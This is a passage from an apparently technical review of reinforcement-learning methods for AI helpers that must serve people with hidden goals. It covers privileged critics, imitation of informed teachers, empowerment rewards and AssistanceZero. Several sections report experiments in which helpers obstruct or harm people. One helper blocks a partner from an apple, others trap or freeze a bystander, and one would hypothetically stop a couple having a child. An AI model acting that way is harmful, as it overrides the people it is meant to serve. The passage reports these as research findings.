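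The critic usually needs a second recurrent network to process the history. Hansen and colleagues proved that the gradient remains unbiased if the critic instead uses the policy's own memory along with the hidden state. In their pursuit problem, this critic outperformed one with its own history network and converged faster. In the two-door game, this critic would need only θ and the helper's running count of moves.

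### Which noise the critic can remove

θ can also reduce the noise in training. For a given history, the variance of the return G splits into two parts:

Var(G | h) = E[ Var(G | h, θ) ] + Var( E[G | h, θ] )

The first part is the variation that remains when the goal is known. The second part is the variation between goals, which a critic given θ can predict.

Suppose the helper always opens the red door after two moves towards red. It will be wrong one time in 17. A critic without θ predicts 0.882, so it scores each success as +0.118 and each failure as −1.882. These scores average to zero over many episodes, but a single failure strongly discourages a sound decision. A critic with θ predicts −1 when the goal is blue, so it scores the failure as zero.

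But knowing θ doesn't help the critic predict luck. At the start of the game, the expected return is 0.588 whichever door the agent wants, so knowing the goal doesn't help the critic predict whether the first few moves will be misleading. In a building game, the plan may explain why large houses earn more than small ones, but not the builder's slips or the helper's random experiments. In the earlier example, the builder's score varies by about 20 points, which makes a helpful habit worth one point hard to detect. If the plan accounts for three quarters of the variance, a perfect critic with θ reduces the number of episodes needed from 1,600 to 400.

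*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* uses the same decomposition but cautions that lower variance doesn't guarantee the values are easier to learn. A better critic also won't produce new experience if the helper has already stopped opening doors.

### What the theory guarantees

An unbiased gradient can still take a long time to reach a good policy. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) derived bounds on how far one algorithm falls short after a given amount of training, with and without the hidden state in the critic. They assume that the helper has a fixed form of memory, which may be too coarse to separate histories that call for different beliefs, a problem they call *aliasing*. For example, a helper that remembers only the last two moves can't tell "red, blue, red" from "blue, red", although the correct belief in red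 is 0.8 after the first and 0.5 after the second.

When the critic doesn't receive the hidden state, aliasing adds one error term to the critic's bound and another to the policy's. More training doesn't shrink either term, but both disappear when the critic also receives the hidden state. This supports the claim that privileged critics speed up learning. However, a different error can increase, because the policy has to fit scores that depend on information it lacks. The bounds also assume linear function approximation and a fixed memory, whereas a recurrent network learns what to remember. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that the result is still informative, since a recurrent network's memory is likely to suffer from aliasing early in training.

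Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, proved that the number of episodes the plain asymmetric actor-critic needs can grow faster than any polynomial, under standard assumptions about computational hardness. This holds even when observations are always somewhat informative, meaning that if two beliefs about the hidden state differ by some amount, the observations they predict differ by at least γ times that amount. (This γ is not the discount factor. For the moves in the two-door game, it is 0.6.) The algorithm does only a fixed amount of computing for each step of experience, so when a problem takes more than polynomial computing time to solve, the algorithm has to collect more than a polynomial amount of experience.

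Their remedy is to do more computing per episode. Their algorithm uses the hidden states to learn a model of the environment, and from it an approximate belief b for each short stretch of recent history z. It then updates the policy for every possible z, including ones that haven't come up in training:

π_new(a | z) ∝ π_old(a | z) · exp( η Σ b(θ | z) · Q(z, θ, a) )

where η sets the size of the update. (Cai and colleagues write the formula for a general hidden state, of which θ is a special case.) The plain algorithm leaves the averaging over θ to chance, as different goals happen to come up, while this one calculates the average directly. The number of episodes is then polynomial. Computing time still grows somewhat faster than that, which is unavoidable even for a planner that knows the environment. The guarantee doesn't cover the agent in the long corridor, whose steps look the same for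 either door, because γ is zero until it turns. The algorithm did better than the plain one on random problems with two or three hidden states, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it would take substantial engineering to apply it to large ones.

A designer may not have all of θ. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* proves that the gradient stays unbiased if the critic receives the history and any signal that depends on the hidden state. For a building helper, the signal could be the style of the house, the plan for one wall, or the action that an expert with access to θ would take.

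The designer then has to choose a signal. One test can be run before training. It removes the parts of the signal and the return that the history and action already predict, then checks whether what is left of the two is related. Another test trains critics with and without the signal and compares their predictions. In one experiment, the agent observed two of five features of the state, and the reward depended almost entirely on two of the others. The total return over training was about 106,000 without privileged information, 119,000 when the critic received all five features, and 123,000 when it received only the two observed features and the two relevant to the reward. Individual runs varied by about 18,000, so the last two figures are too close to rank. On 12 standard benchmarks, well-chosen partial signals often matched or beat the full state, although the critic without privileged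 information did best on one benchmark.

### Tests with world models and language models

Privileged information can also improve a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen next so that the policy can train on imagined episodes. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) builds on Dreamer, a system that compresses each observation into a code, predicts the next code from the past and trains its policy on sequences of predicted codes. An earlier variant, the Informed Dreamer, also had to reconstruct privileged information from these codes. But it made the codes from observations alone, so they often lacked the information needed to do this.

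The new version adds a second encoder that receives the privileged information during training. The model learns to predict this encoder's codes from the history, and the ordinary encoder learns to match the predictions. After training, the policy uses only the ordinary encoder. In an assistance game, the privileged information would include θ, so the model would learn to predict the goal as part of predicting the future, which is close to explicit goal inference.

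The experiments used three groups of tasks: hiking across a mountain with a noisy altitude reading, memory games, and controlling simulated bodies given joint velocities but not joint positions. Averaged over five runs, the new version matched or outperformed both Dreamer and the Informed Dreamer in all but four environments. It also matched or outperformed Scaffolder, which trains two world models, in all environments except two in hiking and two in body control. It took about 20% longer to train than Dreamer, while Scaffolder took 80–120% longer. None of the tasks involves helping another agent, so the results show only that the method can handle hidden physical states.

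In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a privileged critic on a helping task. The helper, a language model, has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a vague description. It can ask questions for up to ten rounds. Another language model plays the human collaborator and answers by consulting reference code that the helper can't see. The helper succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

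The critic receives the conversation and the reference code. It learns from pairs of past conversations about the same task, and has to give the turns of the more successful conversation a higher total score. Next, the helper generates 16 possible replies for each turn, the critic ranks them, and training makes replies from the top half more likely than replies from the bottom half. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, as the helper, the success rates were:

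| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Comparing whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| Critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Access to the reference code improved results by about nine percentage points. Without it, using the critic was worse than using no critic. A question to the user earns no immediate reward, so its quality is hard to judge from the conversation alone, but a critic with the code can check whether the question asked about a detail that matters. The method needed plenty of data, and with only 3,000 training conversations it did worse than comparing whole conversations. The proof of an unbiased gradient doesn't directly apply here, because the helper learns from rankings of its replies instead of from the policy gradient.

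### Copying a teacher that knows the goal

A simpler way to use θ is to train a teacher that receives it and have the helper copy the teacher's actions. The teacher faces an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve, and the helper gets a correct answer at every step instead of an occasional reward.

Imitating a teacher that knows the goal fails completely in the two-door game. The teacher opens the correct door at once, which is red in half the episodes and blue in the other half, and the helper has seen no moves from which it could predict the color. The best it can do by imitation is to open each door half the time, which earns 0, while a helper that looks can earn 0.588. More demonstrations won't help, because the teacher never looks and so gives the helper no example of looking to copy.

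Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a perfect imitator averages the teacher's actions over whatever it can't observe. They call the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. In their example, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student must learn by trial and error. Of three other doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2. A student that imitates it picks one of those three doors at random and gets −2/3 on average, though it could have gotten 1 with the code. Further training on reward may not fix this, because the student has learned to ignore the coded door and would have to enter a long code correctly by chance.

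Imitation can work if the student's history reveals the hidden state. Cai and colleagues proved that if the history always determines the state exactly, copying an informed teacher takes only polynomial data and computing time. Imitation earned the highest average reward on all eight of their small test problems of this kind, though its lead was often smaller than the variation between runs. A helper would meet this condition if its partner always announced the goal before the helper had to act, but that would remove most of the helping problem.

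In *To Distill or Decide*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks. The better method depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. They also found that the teacher that performs the task best isn't always the best one to copy, and that adding noise to the teacher's movements while it trains can improve the student.

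Language models can have the same problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that receives extra information, such as a worked solution. In one set of experiments, this lowered scores by up to 17% (relative) for models that reason at length before answering, but it helped models trained simply to follow instructions. According to the review, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the model may memorise it instead of learning from it.

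Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher only where the student could know what the teacher would do. They train an auxiliary network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. Where its predictions closely match the teacher's actions, the student mostly imitates, and elsewhere it mostly learns from reward. At the start of the two-door game, the auxiliary network can only guess, so the student would learn mostly from reward. After a lead of two moves, the network would be right 94% of the time, and imitation would be safe. But it would be right 80% of the time after a single move, when the student should still look again, so the designer has to set the threshold for imitation carefully. Across 13 tasks, the method outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and simpler combinations of the two.

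*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead adds prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring, so that the student can weigh gathering information against copying the expert. A privileged critic avoids the problem differently: it can use the teacher's action as another input for predicting the return, while the helper remains free to gather information.

### Where the values would come from

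The main objection is that, with real people, a designer has no θ to give the critic. A person may be unable to state their preferences fully, or may not have settled them yet. Designers have three ways around this.

The first is to train with simulated people, whose values the designer chooses. The critic then receives those values exactly, but the helper learns to assist simulated people, and how well this carries over to real people depends on the quality of the simulation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product they want, while their simulated one can always consult finished code.

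Designers can also start from tasks with a known answer. In a second task, Zhou and colleagues took existing web pages and had a language model play someone who wanted each page built. This gave them 10,000 training tasks, and they didn't have to ask anyone about their values. The method works for products that a designer can compare with a finished example, but it is harder to see how it would work for comfort or privacy at home.

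The remaining option is to get labels afterwards, such as by recording which file a user eventually opened or asking what they had wanted. The theory of contexts revealed in hindsight suggests that even late labels can be valuable. But the label must not depend on what the helper did. Suppose a user has no strong preference about colour and accepts the blue web page that the helper happened to make. If the designer records "wanted blue", the label partly reflects the helper's own choice. The proof that the gradient is unbiased then no longer applies, because it requires that the helper's action reveal nothing about θ beyond what the history does.

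Mistakes in θ also matter less in the critic's input than in the reward. If a label is wrong at random and the designer gives it only to the critic, it is still a signal that depends on the hidden state, so it may slow learning but doesn't change what the helper is learning to do. If the designer computes the reward from the same label, the helper learns to serve the wrong goal. A helper trained with memory and reward alone has the same weakness, so the objection applies to any method whose training reward depends on θ. If people can only rate the result, without saying what they wanted, the designer has a reward but no θ to give the critic.

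## The view that a helper can do without knowing the other agent's values

If people can't say what they want or rate the result, the designer has no reward that depends on θ. Some researchers think a helper can still learn to be useful, because some actions help under almost any goal. For example, someone walking towards a door with both hands full will usually be glad if we open it, and we don't need to know where they are going. The designer can therefore train the helper on a substitute reward that measures how many options the other agent has.

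Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, base this idea on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate things, such as resources, survival and freedom to act. AI safety researchers usually treat this as a warning, because a powerful AI system might compete with people for those things. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead infer that if nearly every agent seeks them, providing them will usually help, whatever the agent's goals.

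They also cite a theorem that Turner and colleagues proved in 2019. Suppose one corridor leads to three rooms, another leads to two similar rooms, and a prize is equally likely to be in any of the five. The corridor with three rooms is the better choice 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, a helper that steers its partner towards that corridor does harm. The theorem extends this reasoning to many decision problems and most distributions of rewards, but only on average.

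### Counting options

The simplest measure, *discrete choice*, is the number of states the helped agent could be in after n steps:

DCₙ(s) = |{ s′ : P(s′ | s) > 0 }|

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that the agent, following its usual policy, ends up in s′. *Entropic choice* also takes into account how likely each state is:

ECₙ(s) = −Σ P(s′ | s) log P(s′ | s)

An agent that is equally likely to end up in any of four places has an entropic choice of 2 bits. If it ends up in one of them 97% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, its discrete choice is still four, but its entropic choice drops to 0.24 bits. *Immediate choice* looks only one step ahead and assumes that different actions lead to different states, so it depends only on the agent's policy:

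IC(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The helper learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its reward at each step is the amount of choice the other agent has. When both agents act in the same world, the helper could raise entropic choice by moving unpredictably. Franzmeyer and colleagues correct for this by measuring only the variety that remains once the helper's own actions are known.

In their first tests, on a small grid, they trained the helped agent to reach an apple, froze its policy and then trained the helper. In one layout, a door blocks the way to the apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a distant switch. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it looked many steps ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards, but it learned nothing useful with a short horizon and little weight on the future.

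In another layout, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the helper only has to stay out of the agent's way. It did so with a long horizon, but with a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards, it stood in the entrance and kept the agent from the apple, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. A helper trained on the agent's true reward succeeded in both layouts.

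Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested *AvE*, the earlier method that rewards the helper for the human's influence over the future. With a horizon of three steps, the helper opened the door but blocked the dead end. With one step, it stayed out of the way but didn't open the door, and with 12 it failed in both layouts. Whether a method of this kind helps or obstructs depends on the horizon, and a designer has no obvious way to choose the horizon without the true reward.

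The larger tests used immediate choice, which is computed directly from the helped agent's policy. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. An agent waiting beside an apple has only one sensible action, so its immediate choice is low until the helper joins it and they can move on. The helper did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

In a game of tag where three helpers protected an agent from pursuers, helpers trained to increase the agent's choice did better than those trained on the agent's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that choice is easier to learn from, even though no substitute can be a better goal than the reward itself. The reward comes mainly when a pursuer catches the agent, whereas choice falls as soon as the pursuers close in.

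These results are encouraging, but the helped agent had the same goal throughout each experiment, so the helper never had to serve agents with different goals.

### Variety and control

An agent can end up in many places without controlling where it goes. Suppose a person can press a red or a blue button, each meant to open the door of the same colour, and presses each half the time. If the buttons are broken and a door opens at random, the person still ends up behind each door half the time, so entropic choice is 1 bit, the same as with working buttons.

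*Empowerment* corrects for this. It measures how much an agent's actions A tell us about the future state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the entropy of the future state, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains when we know the action. Working buttons give 1 bit of empowerment, broken ones give 0, and buttons that open the right door 90% of the time give 0.53. The original definition uses the action probabilities that maximise H(S′) − H(S′ | A), so it measures the control an agent could have. *Effective empowerment* uses the agent's actual behaviour instead.

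Empowerment is hard to compute in large environments. *AvE* approximates it by simulating random behaviour and measuring how widely the final states vary. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead estimates effective empowerment from experience, in four steps:

1. Record the state s, the helper's action aᴿ and the human's action aᴴ, along with a state s⁺ from later in the same episode.
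2. Train three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. φ receives the state and both actions, φ′ receives the state and only the helper's action, and ψ receives the later state.
3. Adjust the networks so that the products φ·ψ and φ′·ψ are high when the inputs come from the same episode and low when they come from different ones. This is *contrastive* learning.
4. Train the helper with the reward (φ − φ′)·ψ.

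Up to a constant, the reward estimates log [ P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ) ]. If pressing the red button raises the probability of ending up in the red room from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward for reaching that room is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. If the button makes no difference, the reward is zero. The helper is therefore rewarded when the human's actions affect which states are reached, and it doesn't have to estimate what the human wants.

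In a grid where the helper clears blocks out of a person's way, this method matched *AvE* with two blocks and clearly beat it with more. In Overcooked, the partner was a network that imitated human players, and the average rewards were:

| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
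| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The method had the highest reward in every kitchen. But reward inference barely beat a random helper in one kitchen and did no better or worse in the others, so the method was compared with a weak version of reward inference. The table doesn't include a helper trained on the true reward, and the experiments didn't involve real people. The helper's behaviour shows a possible disadvantage of following the human's lead. In the coordination ring, it waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

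### Why options are not enough

In the two-door game, if each door leads to equally many places, opening either one gives the same discrete choice, so a helper that maximises choice has no basis for picking between them. Watching the agent doesn't change either door's score, so the helper has no reason to watch. It opens an arbitrary door and earns 0 on average, while the best helper earns 0.588 when the goal is hidden.

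If the rooms differ in size, the helper always opens the door to the larger one. If only 20% of agents want that room, the helper earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average.

With only one door, the same helper does as well as one that knows the goal. Opening the door adds reachable places and removes none, so the helper opens it at once and earns 1. The same is true if it can open both doors. The approach works when the helper can add options without taking others away, but it can fail when the helper has to choose between them.

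Measures that use the agent's actual behaviour can do better, because behaviour contains evidence about θ. Suppose the agent goes to its preferred door 80% of the time and to the other door otherwise. If the door it chooses is open, it goes in and is equally likely to end up in any of eight places; if not, it waits outside. If waiting outside counts as a single place, opening the preferred door gives an entropic choice of 3.12 bits and opening the other gives 1.32, so the helper has a reason to find out which door the agent prefers.

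But an agent that knows what it wants may vary its behaviour very little. Suppose that it always goes straight to its favourite chair in the preferred room, and wanders only if it enters the wrong one. Opening the preferred door now gives 0.72 bits and opening the wrong one still gives 1.32, so by this measure the helper should open the wrong door.

There are theorems linking empowerment to reward, but they depend on assumptions about what people might want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, with a long enough horizon,

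√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, β is how reliably the human picks good actions, and J is the human's reward averaged over possible reward functions. High empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward. The proof assumes that the human can reach every state and that no state is more likely to matter than any other.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for an agent that learns a set of skills and then picks the best one for a newly revealed reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the average reward from the best skill is at least about half the information, measured in natural units, that the choice of skill gives about the future state. This is only a lower bound, so more empowerment doesn't always mean more reward. In the paper's example, the agent can reliably reach either of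 two places from one position, and can aim for any of three places from another but sometimes misses. The first position has more empowerment, but the second allows higher rewards on average.

They also show that the connection can disappear when people care about some states more than others, or when states are continuous. Suppose a robot lets us put our cup on exactly the spot we choose out of a thousand, all within a millimetre of each other. This gives us about 10 bits of empowerment, but we would hardly care which spot the cup was on.

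*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs an example in which a helper that maximises empowerment makes every goal impossible. A human has three steps and one of four possible goals. The helper can either let the human reach the goals or activate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. If the helper activates the switches, the human can flip one or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Otherwise the human can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so the helper activates the switches.

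Their preferred alternative is to count goals instead of states. The designer lists the possible goals and estimates C(g), the probability that the human would achieve goal g by pursuing it. The human's power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where a ζ above 1 favours reliable success over uncertain success. In the example, the human's power is 2 with the goals available, while the switch board makes every C(g) zero. The helper needs a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them, but no belief about which goal this person has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defends leaving out that belief on the grounds that people's goals change and that behaviour may never identify them.

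This removes worthless options from the count, but it doesn't solve the two-door game. If the list contains both rooms, opening either door makes one of the two goals achievable, so the scores are equal again. To choose a door, the helper needs evidence about which goal the agent has, which explicit goal inference provides.

### Coding assistants that stop early

Empowerment is useful for training language-model assistants, which often do too much. A coding assistant may suggest a large block of code containing one wrong assumption that the user then has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the user has a decision to make.

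Their method takes existing programs and cuts each one off at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the assistant trains on the longest continuation ℓ of the original text for which

−log₂ P(ℓ) < η

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.81, and all four have a probability of 0.41. With η = 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the user. Text that anyone could predict carries little information about what this user wants, so the user loses little influence when the assistant writes it.

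The method only approximates empowerment. The unpredictability of the user's next piece of text is an upper limit on how much that text affects the rest of the program, and Ellis and colleagues estimate this unpredictability from a single example. But the method is simple and needs no ratings or goal labels. In a test where a language model simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded more than twice as often as the strongest baseline.

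A further study with 18 people used a looser threshold chosen in a pilot. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy the trained assistant more than an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained one, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less, and the study had no untrained assistant that was equally brief.

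Training on what users like may not have the same effect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out replies that could undermine a user's autonomy. A *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer, sometimes favoured such replies over better ones. The study suggests adding empowerment to the training signal, because users' immediate satisfaction may not reflect the long-term effects on them.

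### Whose options count

More options for one person can mean fewer for another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and a helper in small grids with walls and boxes. They trained the helper either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal, and then measured the bystander's empowerment. The table shows how often it was lower than with a helper that acted at random, over 100 layouts for each kind of helper:

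| What the helper can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The helpers harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The helpers that could freeze the bystander did so when it moved near the user.

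Goal inference did more harm than empowerment in the last two rows, and the difference in the first two was too small to be conclusive. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring helper treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already modelled them as random. This counts in favour of empowerment, but a bystander still lost influence in at least 27% of layouts.

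Rewarding the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where helping the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an aggregate that gives more weight to people with less power. A designer who uses any such formula avoids specifying what people want, but still has to make a value judgement about how much one person's options are worth compared with another's.

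Even with only one person, more options aren't always better. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will leave them with fewer choices of holiday. A helper that maximised their options might try to stop them from having the child.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Another substitute is the agent's own experience. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, study agents that each have their own reward and can't see anyone else's. During training, they can see what the others observe and do. Agent i learns a model fᵢ of its own reward and applies it to what happens to agent j:

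r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

where oⱼ and oⱼ′ are what j observes before and after its action aⱼ. The estimate r̂ᵢⱼ is the reward that i would have expected in j's place. Self Other-Modeling used an agent's own policy to work out its partner's goal in a similar way, but here the agent never infers a goal.

The agent keeps a running total of these estimates for each of the others and feeds the totals into a *social preference*, a rule for how much weight it gives them. A benevolent agent gains when the others do well on average, and an inequity-averse agent loses when it is ahead of or behind them. Training can use the social preference in two ways. *Self-Referenced Reward* adds it to the agent's reward. *Self-Referenced Advantage* leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action.

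Running totals count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned a river has a low total even though apples will soon grow because of its work. Some versions therefore add a look-ahead, in which agent i uses its own critic to estimate how much reward it would get from j's position.

Mohamed and colleagues tested this in three *social dilemmas*, games in which each agent does best by being selfish but the group does best if its members cooperate:

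- In Escape Room, pulling a lever costs 1, and if enough agents pull it together, each agent standing at the door earns 10. With five agents, three must pull, so the group can earn at most 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.
- In Clean Up, apples are worth 1 each but stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing.
- In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so eating the last ones in a patch destroys it. Agents can also fire a beam that costs the shooter 1 and the target 50.

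Agents trained with plain PPO never learned to pull the lever. The best self-referenced agents reached the maximum of 17, as did agents that could see the true rewards. The self-referenced agents had learned from their own escapes that reaching the door is worth 10, so they could recognise the benefit to others.

In Clean Up, the highest total, 1,530, came from benevolent agents that saw the true rewards. But the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with self-referenced rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12% less in total, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They also outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards but had no look-ahead. The advantage probably comes from the look-ahead, not from hiding the rewards.

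Commons Harvest was the exception. Benevolent self-referenced agents earned twice as much in total as plain PPO agents, but agents that saw the true rewards earned even more. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to poor reward estimates. The reward model and the policy shared image features that hadn't been trained to recognise rewards, and the large beam penalty dominated what the reward model learned. The extra apples went almost entirely to one agent, so access to the true rewards increased production without making the group as a whole better off.

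When agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead led inequity-averse agents to stop cooperating. They compared their own position with an estimate based on a different part of the map and reacted to gaps that didn't exist. Benevolent agents that used the estimates only in the policy update continued to cooperate.

*Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two-player dilemmas. The agent predicts how the other player will respond to an action, then uses its own value function with the roles swapped to estimate what the outcome is worth to that player. It adds this estimate to its own value. Two such agents learned to cooperate even when their payoffs differed, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order.

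Against a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the purely cooperative version of the agent earned 0.7 per round while the partner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch to a hostile policy when its partner stops cooperating, which brought the two players' total close to the maximum of 6. In a helping problem, only the partner's 3.7 would count, so there would be nothing to punish. The prediction method could carry over to a helper, but the switching addresses a conflict of interest that a helper doesn't have.

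Judging others by oneself works best when everyone values the same things. In most of Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, every agent had the same reward function, so an agent with a good model of its own reward also had a good model of everyone else's. In Clean Up, they also tested agents with different values by making apples worth a reward of 2 for two of the five agents. The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly than those that saw the true rewards, and collected a similar total. But neither kind of agent gave more apples to those that valued them more.

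This is a mild test, because all five agents were still rewarded for apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that a model of one's own reward doesn't work for agents whose rewards come from different events. In the two-door game, a helper that prefers the blue room would open the blue door for everyone. It would be right half the time and earn 0 on average, no matter how accurately it had learned its own reward.

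## Does separate goal prediction beat end-to-end learning?

A helper with memory can in principle learn to infer θ from reward alone, but a separate prediction task might help it learn faster or become more useful. In *end-to-end learning*, the training algorithm adjusts the whole network, including what it remembers, to increase reward. With separate prediction, part of the network also learns to predict the goal or the helped agent's next action, and the helper may use these predictions to plan.

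Separate goal prediction beat end-to-end learning most clearly in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built. But their method differs from end-to-end learning in several ways, and it takes some work to tell which differences mattered.

### The Minecraft comparison

The game takes place in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The plans come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, with larger houses scaled down to fit. At each step, a player can wait, move, or place or break a block within reach. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, counting every position and type of block, although few are valid at any moment. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

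In the main comparison, the builder was a network that imitated human players, and its policy stayed fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained helpers for it with PPO and with their own method, AssistanceZero. They then tested each helper on 1,000 episodes with houses that hadn't come up in training. Each PPO variant in the table after the first keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Helper | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share of house built by the helper |
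|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + extra loss for choosing the wrong type of block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the builder contributed about 53% of the house, compared with 71% when working alone, and the pair finished nine percentage points more than the builder did alone. The best PPO helper saved the builder only nine actions. Some of the differences between the PPO helpers may be luck, since one built 3.5% of the house and an appendix run with apparently the same settings built 0.0%.

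Laidlaw and colleagues add that PPO easily builds houses when it knows the plan, which suggests that it struggles as a helper because the plan is hidden. But in those runs PPO was building alone. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes and 99% in ten, while people finished 25% and 80%. It had also trained for 32 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for the PPO helper, and had no partner adding noise to its reward. None of the experiments includes a helper that sees the plan, so we don't know how much of a house such a helper would build. The 27% could be close to the best possible or well below it.

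### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. To simulate a move, the search has to know what happens next and what reward it brings. A helper knows neither, because the next state depends on the builder and the reward depends on the plan. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. A single recurrent network reads the history and has four outputs, called *heads*:

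- The policy head gives a probability for each action the helper could take.
- The value head estimates the return still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each position in the space, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The builder head gives a probability for each action the builder might take next.

The goal head predicts each position separately, so it needs only 11,000 numbers to cover more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It can't represent the belief that the walls are either all stone or all wood. But the reward for placing a block depends only on what the plan has in that position, so the separate probabilities are enough to estimate that reward.

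During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each action. A simulation goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current history h, pick the helper's action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average return that earlier simulations found for a, N(h, a) is how many of them tried it, and N(h) is the total for all actions. π comes from the policy head, and c sets how much the search explores.
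2. Draw the builder's action from the builder head and work out the new state of the site.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities. If the plan has stone in some position with probability 0.7, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Continue from the new history in the same way until the simulation reaches one that the search hasn't visited before. The value head estimates the return from there.
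5. Use the total to update Q for every action along the path.

The helper then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

An agent that plans this way can tell when waiting for more evidence is worthwhile. After one move towards red in the two-door game, for example, the search would simulate the possible next moves and find that looking again is worth more than opening the red door.

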